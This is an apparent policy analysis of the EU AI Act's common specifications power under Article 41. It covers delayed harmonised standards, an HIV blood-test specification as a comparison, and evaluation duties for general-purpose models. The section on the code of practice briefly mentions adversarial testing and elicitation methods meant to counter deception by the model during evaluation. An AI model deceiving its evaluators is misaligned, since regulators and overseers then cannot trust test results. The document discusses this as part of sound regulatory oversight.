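According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 41*, the Commission must first have asked CEN, CENELEC or ETSI for a harmonised standard on the requirement in question. It can't bypass them merely because it expects them to be slow. One of four things must then have gone wrong:

- None of the bodies accepted the request.
- They did not deliver the standards by the deadline.
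- The standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights concerns.
- The standards do not comply with the request.

Another condition is that the Official Journal cites no harmonised standard covering the requirement, and no such citation is expected "within a reasonable period". The Act does not define that period.

This last condition limits what the Commission can do about fundamental rights. Suppose it cites a risk management standard and discovers a year later that companies are using the standard to justify serious discrimination. Even though the standard is weak on fundamental rights, the Commission would have to withdraw its reference from the Official Journal before adopting a common specification. The Commission is in a much better position if it notices the weakness when it reviews the standard before citation.

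Once the Commission believes the conditions are met, it informs the committee of national governments that deals with standards, but does not need the committee's agreement at this point. While drafting, it must consult the Act's advisory forum, whose members come from companies, civil society and universities. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI have permanent seats on the forum, so they can comment on the text that would be used in place of their own standards. National governments, but not the European Parliament, then vote on the draft, and the Commission cannot adopt it if a qualified majority votes against.

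A system that follows all or part of a common specification is presumed to conform to the requirements covered by the parts it follows. A member state that finds a specification inadequate can send the Commission a detailed explanation, and the Commission amends the specification "if appropriate". The Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard, but Article 41 gives it no such right over a common specification.

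When the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same requirement, it must repeal the common specification or the parts that overlap. Article 41 provides no transition period, so a company that built its tests around the common specification could have to switch to the harmonised standard or lose the presumption of conformity. The Commission could probably give companies more time by delaying the date the repeal takes effect.

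### How the legislators narrowed the power

The Commission's 2021 proposal would have given it much more discretion. It could have adopted common specifications where no harmonised standards existed, where it considered the existing ones insufficient, or where it saw a need to address specific safety or fundamental rights concerns. It would not have had to request a standard first or wait for a deadline to pass.

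The Council's position of December 2022 and the Parliament's position of June 2023 replaced this discretion with conditions. Industry associations and the standards bodies had pressed for limits because they feared that the Commission would sideline a process in which companies provide most of the technical knowledge. Recital 121 of the final Act calls common specifications an "exceptional fall back solution" and says the Commission should consider, before resorting to them, whether a standard is delayed because it is technically complex.

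Requiring the Commission to request a standard first was sensible, since otherwise few companies would send engineers to a committee whose work the Commission might replace at any time. But the legislators also gave up a quick way to fix bad standards. The 2021 text would have let the Commission supplement a cited standard it found insufficient. Now it has to remove the citation first, which leaves companies without a presumption of conformity on that requirement until the replacement is ready.

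### Departing from a common specification

A company that does not follow a cited standard has to show only that its system meets the Act. Article 41(5) is stricter about common specifications. A company that departs from one must "duly justify" that its own solution meets the requirements "to a level at least equivalent thereto". The wording is clumsy, but the natural reading is that the common specification sets the level. The 2021 proposal was clearer, because it required solutions at least equivalent to the specifications themselves.

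Suppose a common specification required makers of hiring software to test it on 5,000 past applications and report the gap in rejection rates between older and younger applicants. A start-up has only 800 applications, so it tests on those and also interviews recruiters. If the 5,000 figure came from a harmonised standard, the start-up could argue that its method met the Act's requirements, whatever the standard recommended. Under a common specification, it would have to show that its method detects unfair gaps about as reliably as the specified test. That would be difficult, because the margin of error with 800 applications is about two and a half times as wide as with 5,000.

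MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* describes common specifications as "mandatory". This is too strong, because a company may still choose another method, although that option might make little difference to a small company without statisticians or lawyers.

The consequences are greater for face recognition, where a company that does not apply an available common specification must go to a notified body for assessment. But if common specifications filled the gaps left by missing standards, a company that applied them could assess itself.

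### Where the Commission could act in late 2026

The Commission has requested the standards, and the standardisation bodies missed the deadline of 31 August 2025. One of the four failures has therefore occurred for every requested subject that still has no standard. When the Commission described the request to the Ombudsman, it left out Article 9, on risk management. This was probably a mistake, since the request includes a standard on that subject.

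The Commission's ability to act on a subject therefore depends mostly on when it can expect to cite a standard for it. A reasonable period should surely end no later than the day companies need the standard, which is 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The table below uses that date and assumes that the other standards progress at the same pace as EN 18286.

| Subject | State of the standard | Could the Commission act now? |
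|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | At enquiry since May 2026 | Probably not |
| Datasets (Article 10) | In development in July 2026, not yet at enquiry | Probably |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | EN 18286 covers one sentence; no separate standard among the ten subjects | Doubtful, because it may not have requested a standard for the rest |
| Logging (Article 12) | At enquiry since May 2026 | Probably not |
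| Transparency (Article 13) | German draft due in January 2027 | Arguable, since the standard may be only weeks late |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | At enquiry since summer 2026 | Probably not |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | No draft listed in August 2026 | Yes |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | At enquiry since May 2026 | Probably not |
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286, cited in October 2026 | No |
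| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | In development in July 2026 | No |

Several of these answers could change if a draft standard fails its enquiry vote. The Commission has a weaker case for acting on every point when AI is part of a regulated product, because the rules for those products start eight months later.

The last two rows would be "no" even if JTC 21 had produced nothing. For high-risk systems, Article 41 covers only the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, and Articles 17 and 43 are in other sections. So even if the conformity assessment standard failed completely, the Commission could not adopt a common specification in its place. Article 41 also covers the obligations of general-purpose model providers, but the Commission has not requested a standard for those, so it cannot use the power for them yet.

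The citation of EN 18286 probably did not end the Commission's power to write common specifications, but a company that disliked one could argue in court that it did. The power exists only if no citation covers "the requirements referred to in Section 2", and EN 18286, the only standard cited so far, covers a sentence of Article 11, which is in that section. Read very literally, this rules out common specifications for accuracy, datasets and everything else in the section. That reading is unlikely to succeed, because Article 41(4) requires the Commission to repeal only those parts of a common specification that overlap with a newly cited standard. This makes sense only if the legislators meant the power to apply to each requirement separately.

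The Commission's legal case for writing common specifications is strongest for accuracy and robustness, but the recital's warning about technical complexity also matters most there. However, the recital only says that the Commission should take this complexity into account, and it would be odd if complexity excused an indefinite delay.

### The Commission's preference for guidance

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission said it was not planning common specifications "at this stage" but could issue guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its assessment. That promise does not cover standards that are not delivered, although lateness is one of the four failures listed in Article 41 and the only one that had clearly occurred. According to MLex, Commission officials also told EU lawmakers that they were not considering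 common specifications despite the delays. By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no change of position.

Guidance is faster than common specifications because it needs neither a failed standardisation request nor a vote by national governments. The Commission can also revise it as methods improve. A hiring-software company that followed official guidance on accuracy would have a reasonable defence in an inspection, since the inspector would be reluctant to contradict the AI Office. But guidance gives no presumption of conformity, and a court could disagree with it. It also would not help face recognition companies avoid a notified body, because under Article 43 only harmonised standards and common specifications count for that purpose.

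According to the same reply, any alternative to the standards must be ready when the obligations start to apply. The Commission would therefore have to write a common specification, consult the forum, win the vote and leave companies a few months to run the tests, all by December 2027. If it waits until late 2027 to see whether JTC 21 has finished, it will be too late to use Article 41 for its main purpose.

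### Is restraint the right policy?

The main argument for using the power is legal certainty. KAN's *Omnibus packages*, from the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, gives this as the European Commission's reason for wanting common specifications when the standards bodies fail. With a common specification, a company would not have to defend its own accuracy tests, even if JTC 21 never finished its standards.

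Common specifications would also address part of Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint about closed drafting. The Commission would publish them free of charge in every official language, and national governments would have voted on them. The EU's rules on access to documents apply to the Commission's drafts and correspondence, although it can refuse some requests. Job applicants would also know that the Commission was responsible if a specification made consulting them optional by using the word "should".

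The Commission would be less independent in reviewing a common specification than in reviewing a harmonised standard. Others write the harmonised standards that the AI Office judges, even if its officials advise them. The AI Office would probably write a common specification itself, decide whether it was good enough and then help to enforce the Act. Member states' votes and complaints would be the main outside check.

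Technology companies have objected most strongly to wider use of the power. Their trade association, DIGITALEUROPE, argued against introducing common specifications across EU product law in *Less paper, more standards* (2025). It blamed the "persistent failure of the citation process" rather than a lack of standards. That does not fit AI, where the Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after CEN and CENELEC approved it and most of the other standards do not exist. It may be a fair description of sectors where finished standards wait a long time for the Commission to cite them.

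A more convincing objection is that the Commission would need the same scarce experts as JTC 21. The Joint Research Centre could help, but officials are less likely than company engineers to know which tests are practical on a real product. Companies may also be more willing to accept a method their own staff helped develop.

The Commission could save time by starting from JTC 21's unfinished text. Under Regulation 1025/2012, the standards bodies must send it a draft on request. But the Commission told the Ombudsman that experts' contributions become the property of CEN and CENELEC for commercial purposes, to benefit the national bodies that sell the standards. The Commission could therefore read the draft but might need permission to publish it as law. Sweden's National Board of Trade, Kommerskollegium, considers the copyright question unresolved and wants an answer that keeps common specifications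 accessible and compatible with international standards.

Exporters are particularly concerned about alignment with international standards. EGMF, a federation of garden machinery makers, signed a joint industry statement warning that common specifications could create a parallel structure that departs from ISO and IEC standards. A manufacturer might then have to run one set of tests for Europe and another for everywhere else. This concern is weaker for AI, because European AI standards will differ from international ones whoever drafts them. The Commission has already rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for the presumption of conformity, and JTC 21 has had to write its own text.

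Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications* (2025) recommends limiting the instrument to well-defined exceptional cases, with clear procedures for transparency and participation. Article 41 already comes fairly close to this. It remains unclear whether any of the AI subjects is exceptional enough.

The Commission should hold off on common specifications for risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. They would arrive at about the same time as the standards, and the Commission would have to repeal them soon afterwards. For accuracy and robustness, however, companies may have to comply for a year or more without a standard. The Commission could start now on a short common specification that covers how to choose and report metrics and what test data to use, and leaves the numerical limits to providers, as JTC 21's drafts do. If JTC 21 catches up, the Commission can drop the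 text before adoption. At worst it would lose some drafting time, and it could still publish the text as guidance.

### The 2025 proposals for other products

The Commission has shown much more interest in common specifications outside AI. On 21 May 2025, as part of its Omnibus IV package, it proposed a directive and a regulation to extend the power across product law. According to their titles, the proposals would amend thirteen directives and seven regulations on products including lifts, radio equipment, pressure vessels and machinery (European Commission, 2025). Some of these laws, such as the Machinery Regulation of 2023, already allow common specifications in some form.

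Neither list includes the AI Act, so the proposals leave Article 41 unchanged. They still matter to some AI providers. A lift with an AI safety component has to meet both the lifts directive and the Act, so its manufacturer could face a common specification under one law and a harmonised standard under the other. The rules for AI in machinery are moving to the Machinery Regulation, so any common specifications for such AI would probably come under that law.

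National governments raised objections within weeks. In comments from June 2025 compiled by the Council of the EU (2025), one government opposed any use of common specifications for manufacturers' quality systems and argued that international standards such as the ISO 9000 series should remain the only source of the presumption of conformity. The AI Act does not allow the use that government opposed, because Article 41 does not cover the quality management requirement in Article 17.

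A committee of the European Parliament proposed tighter limits in February 2026. The Commission could adopt common specifications only as a "last resort" and only to address an "urgent concern" about non-compliant products. The Commission would have to keep the Parliament informed, and the Parliament could send it a detailed explanation of any shortcoming, which Article 41 lets only member states do. In its amendments to the directive, the committee added that other measures must be unable to deal with the concern adequately. The power would lapse once the revised law on standardisation entered into force.

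These conditions serve a different purpose from those in Article 41, because they depend on a danger in the market rather than a missing standard. Under a rule like this, the Commission could hardly write a common specification on AI accuracy before December 2027, because no hiring tool can fail to comply with a requirement that does not yet apply.

By March 2026 the Parliament and the Council were negotiating the regulation, and the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) shows the institutions' texts side by side. The Council's presidency circulated a provisional agreement on 25 May (Council of the EU, *Omnibus IV (Small mid-caps and digitalisation)*, 2026). The Publications Office of the EU's catalogue entry *Omnibus IV Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* lists a version labelled "Final compromise text". A compromise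 text changes the law only after both institutions formally adopt it.

### The 2026 proposal to replace Regulation 1025/2012

Kommerskollegium had warned that extending common specifications just before a wider reform could cause fragmentation and uncertainty. The Commission answered that the reform would not solve the system's immediate difficulties, so common specifications were needed in the meantime. The reform proposal, COM(2026) 780, followed on 6 October 2026. 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026), a Dutch government note for its parliament, shows that the proposal is going through the Council's competitiveness formation.

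The proposal would clarify the role of common specifications as a "targeted fallback", according to EUbusiness. There is good reason to do this in a general law, because legislators have been adding the power to write these specifications to one product law after another, with different conditions. Adach lists this among the pressures that led to the revision. A manufacturer covered by several laws would benefit from one set of rules on when the Commission can use the power.

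Other parts of the proposal could reduce the need for the fallback. If companies could use interim documents to support conformity, JTC 21 might release an early text on accuracy long before the full standard was ready. Free online repositories would give the public access to harmonised standards too, which would remove one advantage of common specifications. Adach also describes plans for designated standards organisations, requests through common specifications and a centre of excellence on standardisation. The Commission may therefore intend to have outside specialists do the technical work, which would partly answer the objection about expertise.

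None of this is likely to help with the AI Act's first deadline. The much narrower Omnibus IV regulation took a year from proposal to provisional agreement, and at the same pace the new standardisation law would reach that stage only in October 2027. Unless the legislators also amend Article 41, the four failures it lists and its "reasonable period" will still apply after the reform. The Commission will almost certainly have to decide what to do about accuracy and robustness under the present rules.

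## Common specifications at work: tests for HIV in blood

The Commission has never used Article 41, but it has been writing common specifications for medical tests since 2002. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2022) contains the current specifications for products in class D, the highest risk class in the EU's 2017 regulation on in vitro diagnostics (products for examining blood and other samples from the body). Class D includes tests for blood groups, HIV, hepatitis B and hepatitis C. An error in one of these tests can kill a patient who receives the tested blood.

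Under the 2017 regulation, the European Commission can adopt common specifications if no harmonised standards exist, the existing ones are not sufficient, or a public health concern needs to be addressed. As under Article 41, a manufacturer that does not follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

### What an HIV screening test must achieve

The specification uses sensitivity and specificity, the measures from the pneumonia example. Here they are the share of infected samples that the test flags and the share of uninfected samples that it clears:

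- sensitivity = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)
- specificity = true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives)

A test that reported every sample as positive would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, so a useful specification has to cover both.

*Analytical and Clinical Performance of VIDAS® HIV DUO AG/AB Assay* (Lemée, Lacôte et al., 2026) evaluates a new test from the French company bioMérieux, with sample sizes taken from the specification. The table compares the main requirements for a laboratory screening test with the study's results. A seroconversion panel is a series of samples from one newly infected person, taken around the time when antibodies first appear.

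| Samples | Minimum number | Required result | bioMérieux's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV-1 positive | 400 | All detected | 436 of 436 |
| HIV-2 positive | 100 | All detected | 133 of 133 |
| Seroconversion panels | 30 | Early detection in line with the state of the art | 40 panels: 13 detected earlier than by the company's previous test, none later |
| Blood donors | 5,000 | Specificity of at least 99.5% | 1 false positive in 5,407 |
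| Hospital patients | 200 | No figure, but the manufacturer must identify any limitations | 1 false positive in 251 |
| Samples likely to confuse the test, such as those from people with related infections | 100 | No figure | No false positives in 272 |

The minimum specificity allows up to 0.5% of donors to get a false positive, which is 25 people in the required sample of 5,000. The laboratory retests any sample that reacts and counts it as a false positive only if it reacts again. In bioMérieux's larger sample, the minimum would have allowed 27 false positives.

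To meet the sensitivity requirement, a test must detect every infected sample in a set of at least 500. A perfect score does not prove that the test never misses an infection, because a test that misses one infected sample in 500 on average would still have about a 37% chance of detecting all 500. For a test that misses one in 100, the chance would be below 1%. The evidence is weaker for HIV-2, the rarer of the two viruses, because the minimum is only 100 samples. A test that misses one HIV-2 sample in 50 would detect all 100 about 13% of the time.

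The specification is stricter about missed infections than about false alarms because a missed infection can give a patient HIV, while a false alarm wastes a donation and worries a healthy donor. If a blood service screened 100,000 donors, ten of whom had HIV, with a test that only just met the minimum requirements, the test would flag those ten and about 500 healthy people. A separate part of the specification therefore covers confirmatory tests, which must produce no false positives when tried on at least 200 donors.

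The minimum performance also depends on the type of test. Rapid tests, which give a quick result without an automated analyser, must detect the same number of infected samples but need a specificity of only 99% in 1,000 donors, which allows ten false positives. For home tests, the manufacturer must also check that at least 100 ordinary people can read the result correctly.

No screening test of this kind can detect an infection immediately. *Comparing specificity and seroconversion sensitivity among major blood screening assays* (Chaves, Schaetzl and Pessl, 2026) reports that three competing tests first reacted an average of about six days after a genetic test had found the virus. An infected donor could test negative during those days even if the test had classified all 500 samples correctly. This is why the specification requires seroconversion panels, and why blood services in France and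 Germany also run genetic tests on donations.

### Where the numbers came from

The main numbers are more than twenty years old. The *Commission Decision on common technical specifications for in vitro-diagnostic medical devices* (2002) required 400 HIV-1 samples, 100 HIV-2 samples, 5,000 donors and a specificity of 99.5%. According to its recitals, public authorities in some member states were already adopting specifications for tests that protected the supply of blood and organs, and scientific experts from "various interested parties" helped draft the European version.

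The decision does not explain why the sample should be 5,000 donors instead of, say, 3,000. The experts probably chose round numbers large enough to expose a bad test and small enough for a manufacturer to collect.

The first specification came about three and a half years after the October 1998 directive that provided for it. The second took longer, although it kept the main numbers. The EU adopted the new regulation on diagnostics in April 2017, and the Commission adopted the specification in July 2022, "after a long wait", as Citeline's *Here At Last* put it. The regulation had by then applied for about six weeks. The specification became compulsory only in July 2024, more than seven years after the EU adopted the regulation. Between July 2022 and July 2024, manufacturers could rely on either the old specification or the new one.

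Technical drafting seems to explain only part of this delay. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, the German authority for vaccines and blood products, wrote in its report for 2019 and 2020 that it had already defined the specifications for high-risk tests. The Commission still had to consult the public, a group of national experts and a committee of national governments. In the public consultation, the trade association MedTech Europe objected that some required samples were very hard to obtain, but the Commission kept the disputed parts, according to MedTech Dive.

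### Updating the specification

The Commission has to adopt an amending act to change a number, as it did several times with the old specification. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/1244* (2019) replaced the table for tests that detect the virus's p24 protein, which appears in the blood before antibodies do. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2020/350* (2020) replaced the table for rapid tests.

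Some changes came from better reference materials. In 2002 the detection limit for hepatitis B was 0.5 nanograms per millilitre, measured against a French and British standard until the World Health Organization (WHO) established its own. By 2020 the limit was 0.130 international units per millilitre, measured against a WHO standard.

In August 2024 the Commission's staff circulated a draft update to the current specification, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/... amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2024). It would revise the existing annexes and add tests for seven more infections, including malaria, dengue and Zika. Manufacturers would have two years to adapt. In April 2026 the Commission's public list of common specifications for diagnostics still showed only the 2022 text.

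Because amendments are slow, the fixed minimums have fallen behind the products. Chaves and colleagues found that each HIV test they compared gave one to three false positives among 2,048 first-time donors, where the minimum would have allowed ten. All three researchers work for Roche, which makes one of the tests, but Roche's had the most false positives of the three tests, so there is little reason to suspect bias on this point. A minimum that every major product easily exceeds can still keep a very bad test off the market, but it no longer helps a blood service choose between good ones.

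The specification partly makes up for this with requirements that set no fixed number. A manufacturer must compare its test directly with a state-of-the-art device, which must already carry the CE mark if such a device is on the market. The test must also match the state of the art in detecting early infection. These requirements become stricter as products improve, without any amendment to the specification, but they leave more room for argument than a count of false positives does.

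### Contact lenses and tattoo lasers

Some common specifications for devices have no pass marks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2346* covers products that resemble medical devices but have no medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses, facial fillers, liposuction equipment and lasers for removing tattoos. Its main annex describes a process, based on ISO 14971, in which the manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable under its own criteria.

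Further annexes list risks and safety measures for each group of products. For contact lenses, the risks listed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022) include sharp edges, too little oxygen reaching the eye and users who do not wash their hands. The lens must let through enough light for good visibility in all conditions of use, but the text gives no figure. The manufacturer also decides how many times a customer may reuse a lens, but must validate that number.

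Two manufacturers could therefore accept different levels of risk and both get the presumption of conformity, though only for the legal requirements on risk management. The Commission chose a common method because the products vary widely. For some products, including certain other items placed in the eye, it had too little information to write a specification.

### Why numbers work for HIV tests

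HIV mutates, but it is stable enough for a written protocol. Scientists have catalogued its subtypes, so the specification can require at least three samples of each available subtype and 40 samples from outside subtype B. The virus does not change in response to the protocol, so publishing the test method in the Official Journal does not make the test easier to pass.

Laboratories can also find out whether a sample is really infected. If the new test and the comparison device disagree, the manufacturer must, under the specification, try further devices, look for a different marker, review the patient's diagnosis or test a later sample from the same person. A later sample is particularly useful when the new test detects an infection that older ones miss, because its correct result would otherwise count as a false positive. For the p24 protein, laboratories everywhere can measure against the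 same WHO reference material.

The samples are comparable from one study to the next. *Evaluation of the MAGLUMI HIV Ab/Ag combi test*, a study of a rival product, used 5,057 donors, 459 samples with HIV-1 antibodies and 105 with HIV-2 antibodies, close to the numbers for bioMérieux's test. Laboratories can also buy seroconversion panels from commercial suppliers, and 17 of the panels used for bioMérieux's test had already appeared in a published study that included the MAGLUMI test. Lemée and colleagues took the MAGLUMI results from that study instead of running the two tests side by side. In this indirect comparison, bioMérieux's test detected infection earlier than the MAGLUMI test in seven panels and later in one.

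Manufacturers could still make the requirement easier to meet by choosing donors who are less likely to cause false positives. Regular donors cause fewer because earlier tests have already excluded many of the people whose blood produces them. The specification therefore requires consecutive donations from at least two centres, including some from first-time donors.

Independent laboratories can check the manufacturer's results. This matters because the evaluation by Lemée and colleagues has several co-authors employed by bioMérieux, which tested all the donor samples at its own site. According to the European Commission, once an EU reference laboratory is in place for a type of class D test, products of that type must undergo performance verification and batch testing. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut opened one of these laboratories in October 2024. The institute had tested batches for notified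 bodies since the end of 1999, so the EU could draw on existing expertise.

Finally, a worse score has a known link to harm. Between 2000 and 2010, mutations in the virus caused several false negatives in German tests, and two transfusions transmitted HIV, according to the science news service idw. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut then required blood services to use genetic tests that detect two separate parts of the virus, so that a mutation in one part would not hide it. By 2020 the institute had seen no further transmission. The 2022 specification has a similar rule for genetic tests that screen for HIV. Two cases are too few to prove that the rule caused the improvement, but the mechanism is clear, and regulators knew exactly which failure to prevent. Hiring software has no equivalent of the later blood sample, because an employer rarely learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the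 job.

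## General-purpose models: a presumption without a standard

No European text sets out how to test a general-purpose AI model for systemic risk in the detail available to makers of HIV tests, who can look up how many infected samples they need. Article 55 of the AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most capable models, which Nannini and colleagues describe as those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations or designated by the Commission. Under Article 55(1)(a), these providers must evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

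The Act does not define "standardised". If it means protocols from a standards body, no provider can comply, because none exist, although the duty has applied since August 2025. A more workable reading is that a provider must follow a written procedure, preferably one that other companies also use, rather than improvise a new test for each model. The AI Office would struggle to justify fining a provider for not following a nonexistent protocol. It could more reasonably object if a company made its tests easier from one model to the next without explanation.

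### The missing request

The presumption of conformity in Article 40 would be broader for models than for high-risk systems, covering all the obligations in Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter V, including documentation, evaluation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. Article 40 expressly includes model providers' obligations, so the doubt about whether EN 18286 can support a presumption for Article 17 would not arise for models.

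But there is no standard, and the Commission has not requested one. The European Parliamentary Research Service confirmed this in October 2026, and there was no sign of a request by early December. The existing request, M/613, can't fill the gap because it covers only high-risk systems. The Commission noted in its recitals that the requirements for those systems depend on their intended purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose.

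Article 40(2) requires the Commission to issue requests "without undue delay" for the high-risk requirements and, "as applicable", for the obligations on models. Elsewhere in Articles 40 and 41, "as applicable" only separates the rules for models from those for systems, so the Commission would have a weak argument if it claimed that the phrase lets it decide whether models need standards.

The Digital Omnibus did not remove the Commission's duty to request standards for general-purpose models. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in its marked-up version of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), was unsure whether a new passage on joint standards replaced all of Article 40(2), but in the official text the passage is "added". The duty has formally applied only since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. A member state or the Parliament could ask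 the Court of Justice to rule that the Commission has failed to act, though after four months the Commission could reply that the delay is not yet "undue".

Without a request, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI could still write a standard on model evaluation, but the Commission could not cite it under the Act. The Commission could not adopt common specifications either, because Article 41 allows them only after a request has failed.

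### Common rules under Article 56(9)

The Commission can also set "common rules" for model providers without first making a standardisation request. Article 56(9), as amended and reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 56*, allows this if a code of practice could not be finalised by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office considers the code inadequate.

The Commission avoided the first situation by a day. It published the code on 10 July 2025 and formally approved it on 1 August, according to the law firm Skadden (2025). The code had missed the Act's earlier deadline of 2 May (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025), but Article 56(9) sets no consequence for missing it.

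The second situation could still arise, because the Commission must keep monitoring the code. If new models made the code's approach to testing obsolete, the AI Office could find it inadequate, and the Commission could then propose common rules and put them to a vote of national governments. The Omnibus gave the assessment to the Commission in Article 56(6) but left Article 56(9) referring to the AI Office's view. This mismatch should not matter much, since the AI Office is part of the Commission.

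The power is awkward to use for a small change. Even to specify how long a cyberattack test should run, the Commission would have to declare the code inadequate, which would weaken the position of every company that had relied on it. The Commission could perhaps limit the finding to one part of the code, but Article 56(9) does not clearly provide for that.

Common rules also differ from common specifications in their effect. Article 56(9) mentions no presumption of conformity, and it lacks the right in Article 41(5) to use an equivalent method instead. The rules could therefore bind providers more tightly than a common specification while giving them less protection. In practice, a company that followed the rules would face little risk of enforcement by the Commission, which would have written them.

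### What providers rely on instead

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) allow providers to use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Meta chose this option in July 2025 when it declined to sign the code, PPC Land reported.

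The Commission promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty than companies that demonstrate compliance in other ways have, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In its FAQ, the Commission calls standards and codes "similar" practical tools but acknowledges that only standards carry a presumption of conformity. Recital 41 of the Omnibus confirms that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not grant this presumption.

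Until July 2026 the Commission could have strengthened the code by approving it in an implementing act, which would have given it "general validity within the Union". The Omnibus removed that option on the grounds that an instrument with so little legal effect did not need formal approval. This reasoning is slightly circular, since approval might have increased that effect.

After the change, Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to an "approved" code, although the Act no longer has a procedure for approving one. Read literally, they might require even a signatory to demonstrate alternative means of compliance. Recital 41 suggests a sensible reading, that providers can rely on a code the Commission has assessed as adequate. The recital cites Article 54(2), on authorised representatives, but evidently means Article 55(2).

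The word "until" could cause two problems. If CEN published a harmonised standard covering only incident reporting, a literal reader might conclude that providers could no longer use the code for anything, including evaluation. Providers might also lose the code before gaining the presumption, which applies only once a standard is cited in the Official Journal. EN 18286 was cited about two and a half months after it was published. A court would probably read the provision obligation by obligation and take "published" to mean cited in the Official Journal, but the Commission should settle both points before any standard appears.

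### What the code leaves open on testing

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test frontier models. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is still far from a protocol, describing model evaluations as "a range of methods" used throughout a model's life. Signatories recognise that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

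The code is more specific about elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full abilities. Appendix 3.2 requires methods that minimise both insufficient effort by testers and deception by the model. The methods must also match the capabilities of the people who might misuse the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the code's examples, which include giving the model more computing time, adding software tools and retraining it for the task. The code does not specify how much computing time to give or which tools to add.

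These choices can change a result substantially. One practice the Future of Life Institute recorded is counting a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in five attempts. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of completing a cyberattack task on each independent attempt. A company that allows one attempt would report 30%, while a company that allows five would report 83%, and both could describe their method as state of the art.

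The code also generally requires independent external evaluators. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider is exempt if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption depends on who counts as qualified. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises an AI Office workshop on that question.

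Each provider has to fill in the rest. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an example safety framework for signatories, with headings for the testing team, its resources, the choice of evaluations and their rigour. The framework contains both sample wording and placeholders. Even the code's organisational parts need interpreting. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) gives a legal analysis and a detailed checklist for a single measure, the one that sets out who in a company is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks.

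This openness lets a company adopt a better test as soon as one exists, without waiting for a committee. But it also means that a signatory has no fixed procedure it can prove it followed.

### An investigation with and without a standard

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its powers include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

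Suppose criminals use a new model to break into hospital networks. The AI Office requests the provider's evaluation records and finds that the provider gave the model one hour for each hacking task. Outside researchers then allow two days and find that the model can do far more.

| | Cited standard | Code of practice | Company's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company has to show | It carried out the written procedure | It kept the code's commitments | Its method is an adequate alternative |
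| The Commission's starting point | It must presume compliance on the points covered | No presumption, but it has endorsed the code | No presumption and no endorsement |
| Likely dispute | Whether a standard with a one-hour limit is out of date | Whether one hour was state of the art | Whether the method was adequate at all |
| Available in December 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |

If a cited standard set the limit at one hour, the company could produce its test logs and claim the presumption. The Commission would have to prove that the evaluation still did not meet Article 55(1)(a), using evidence such as the researchers' results. It would then be challenging a standard that it had reviewed and cited.

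The Commission can accept that the code is adequate but argue that the company did not follow it. Criminals can easily leave a model running for two days, so a one-hour test arguably did not match the capabilities of likely attackers. The company would have to defend the one-hour limit with its own evidence, such as earlier experiments in which longer runs made no difference.

The two cases differ less than the Commission's FAQ implies. In either case, the Commission would probably have to prove the infringement before imposing a fine, as it does in competition law. It would also struggle to punish a company for doing something the code plainly allowed. The code even has an advantage, since Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to take commitments made under a code into account when it sets a fine.

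A cited standard would still protect the company better, because it would limit the Commission's discretion. For hiring software, the Commission cites the standard and a national authority enforces the law, but for models the Commission does both. During an investigation, it can change its view of what the code's "state of the art" requires, but it would have to presume that a company following a cited standard complied with the law until it had evidence to the contrary.

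Neither route would settle whether a provider had complied, because Article 55 separately requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A company that ran a perfect test, found a dangerous ability and released the model without safeguards could still be in breach.

### Waiting for the code, or requesting a standard now

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission wants to try out the code before it requests a standard. Standards would build on what companies and officials learn from using the code. The Commission's priorities for 2026 focused on other work, including procedural rules for general-purpose models, according to MLex's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*.

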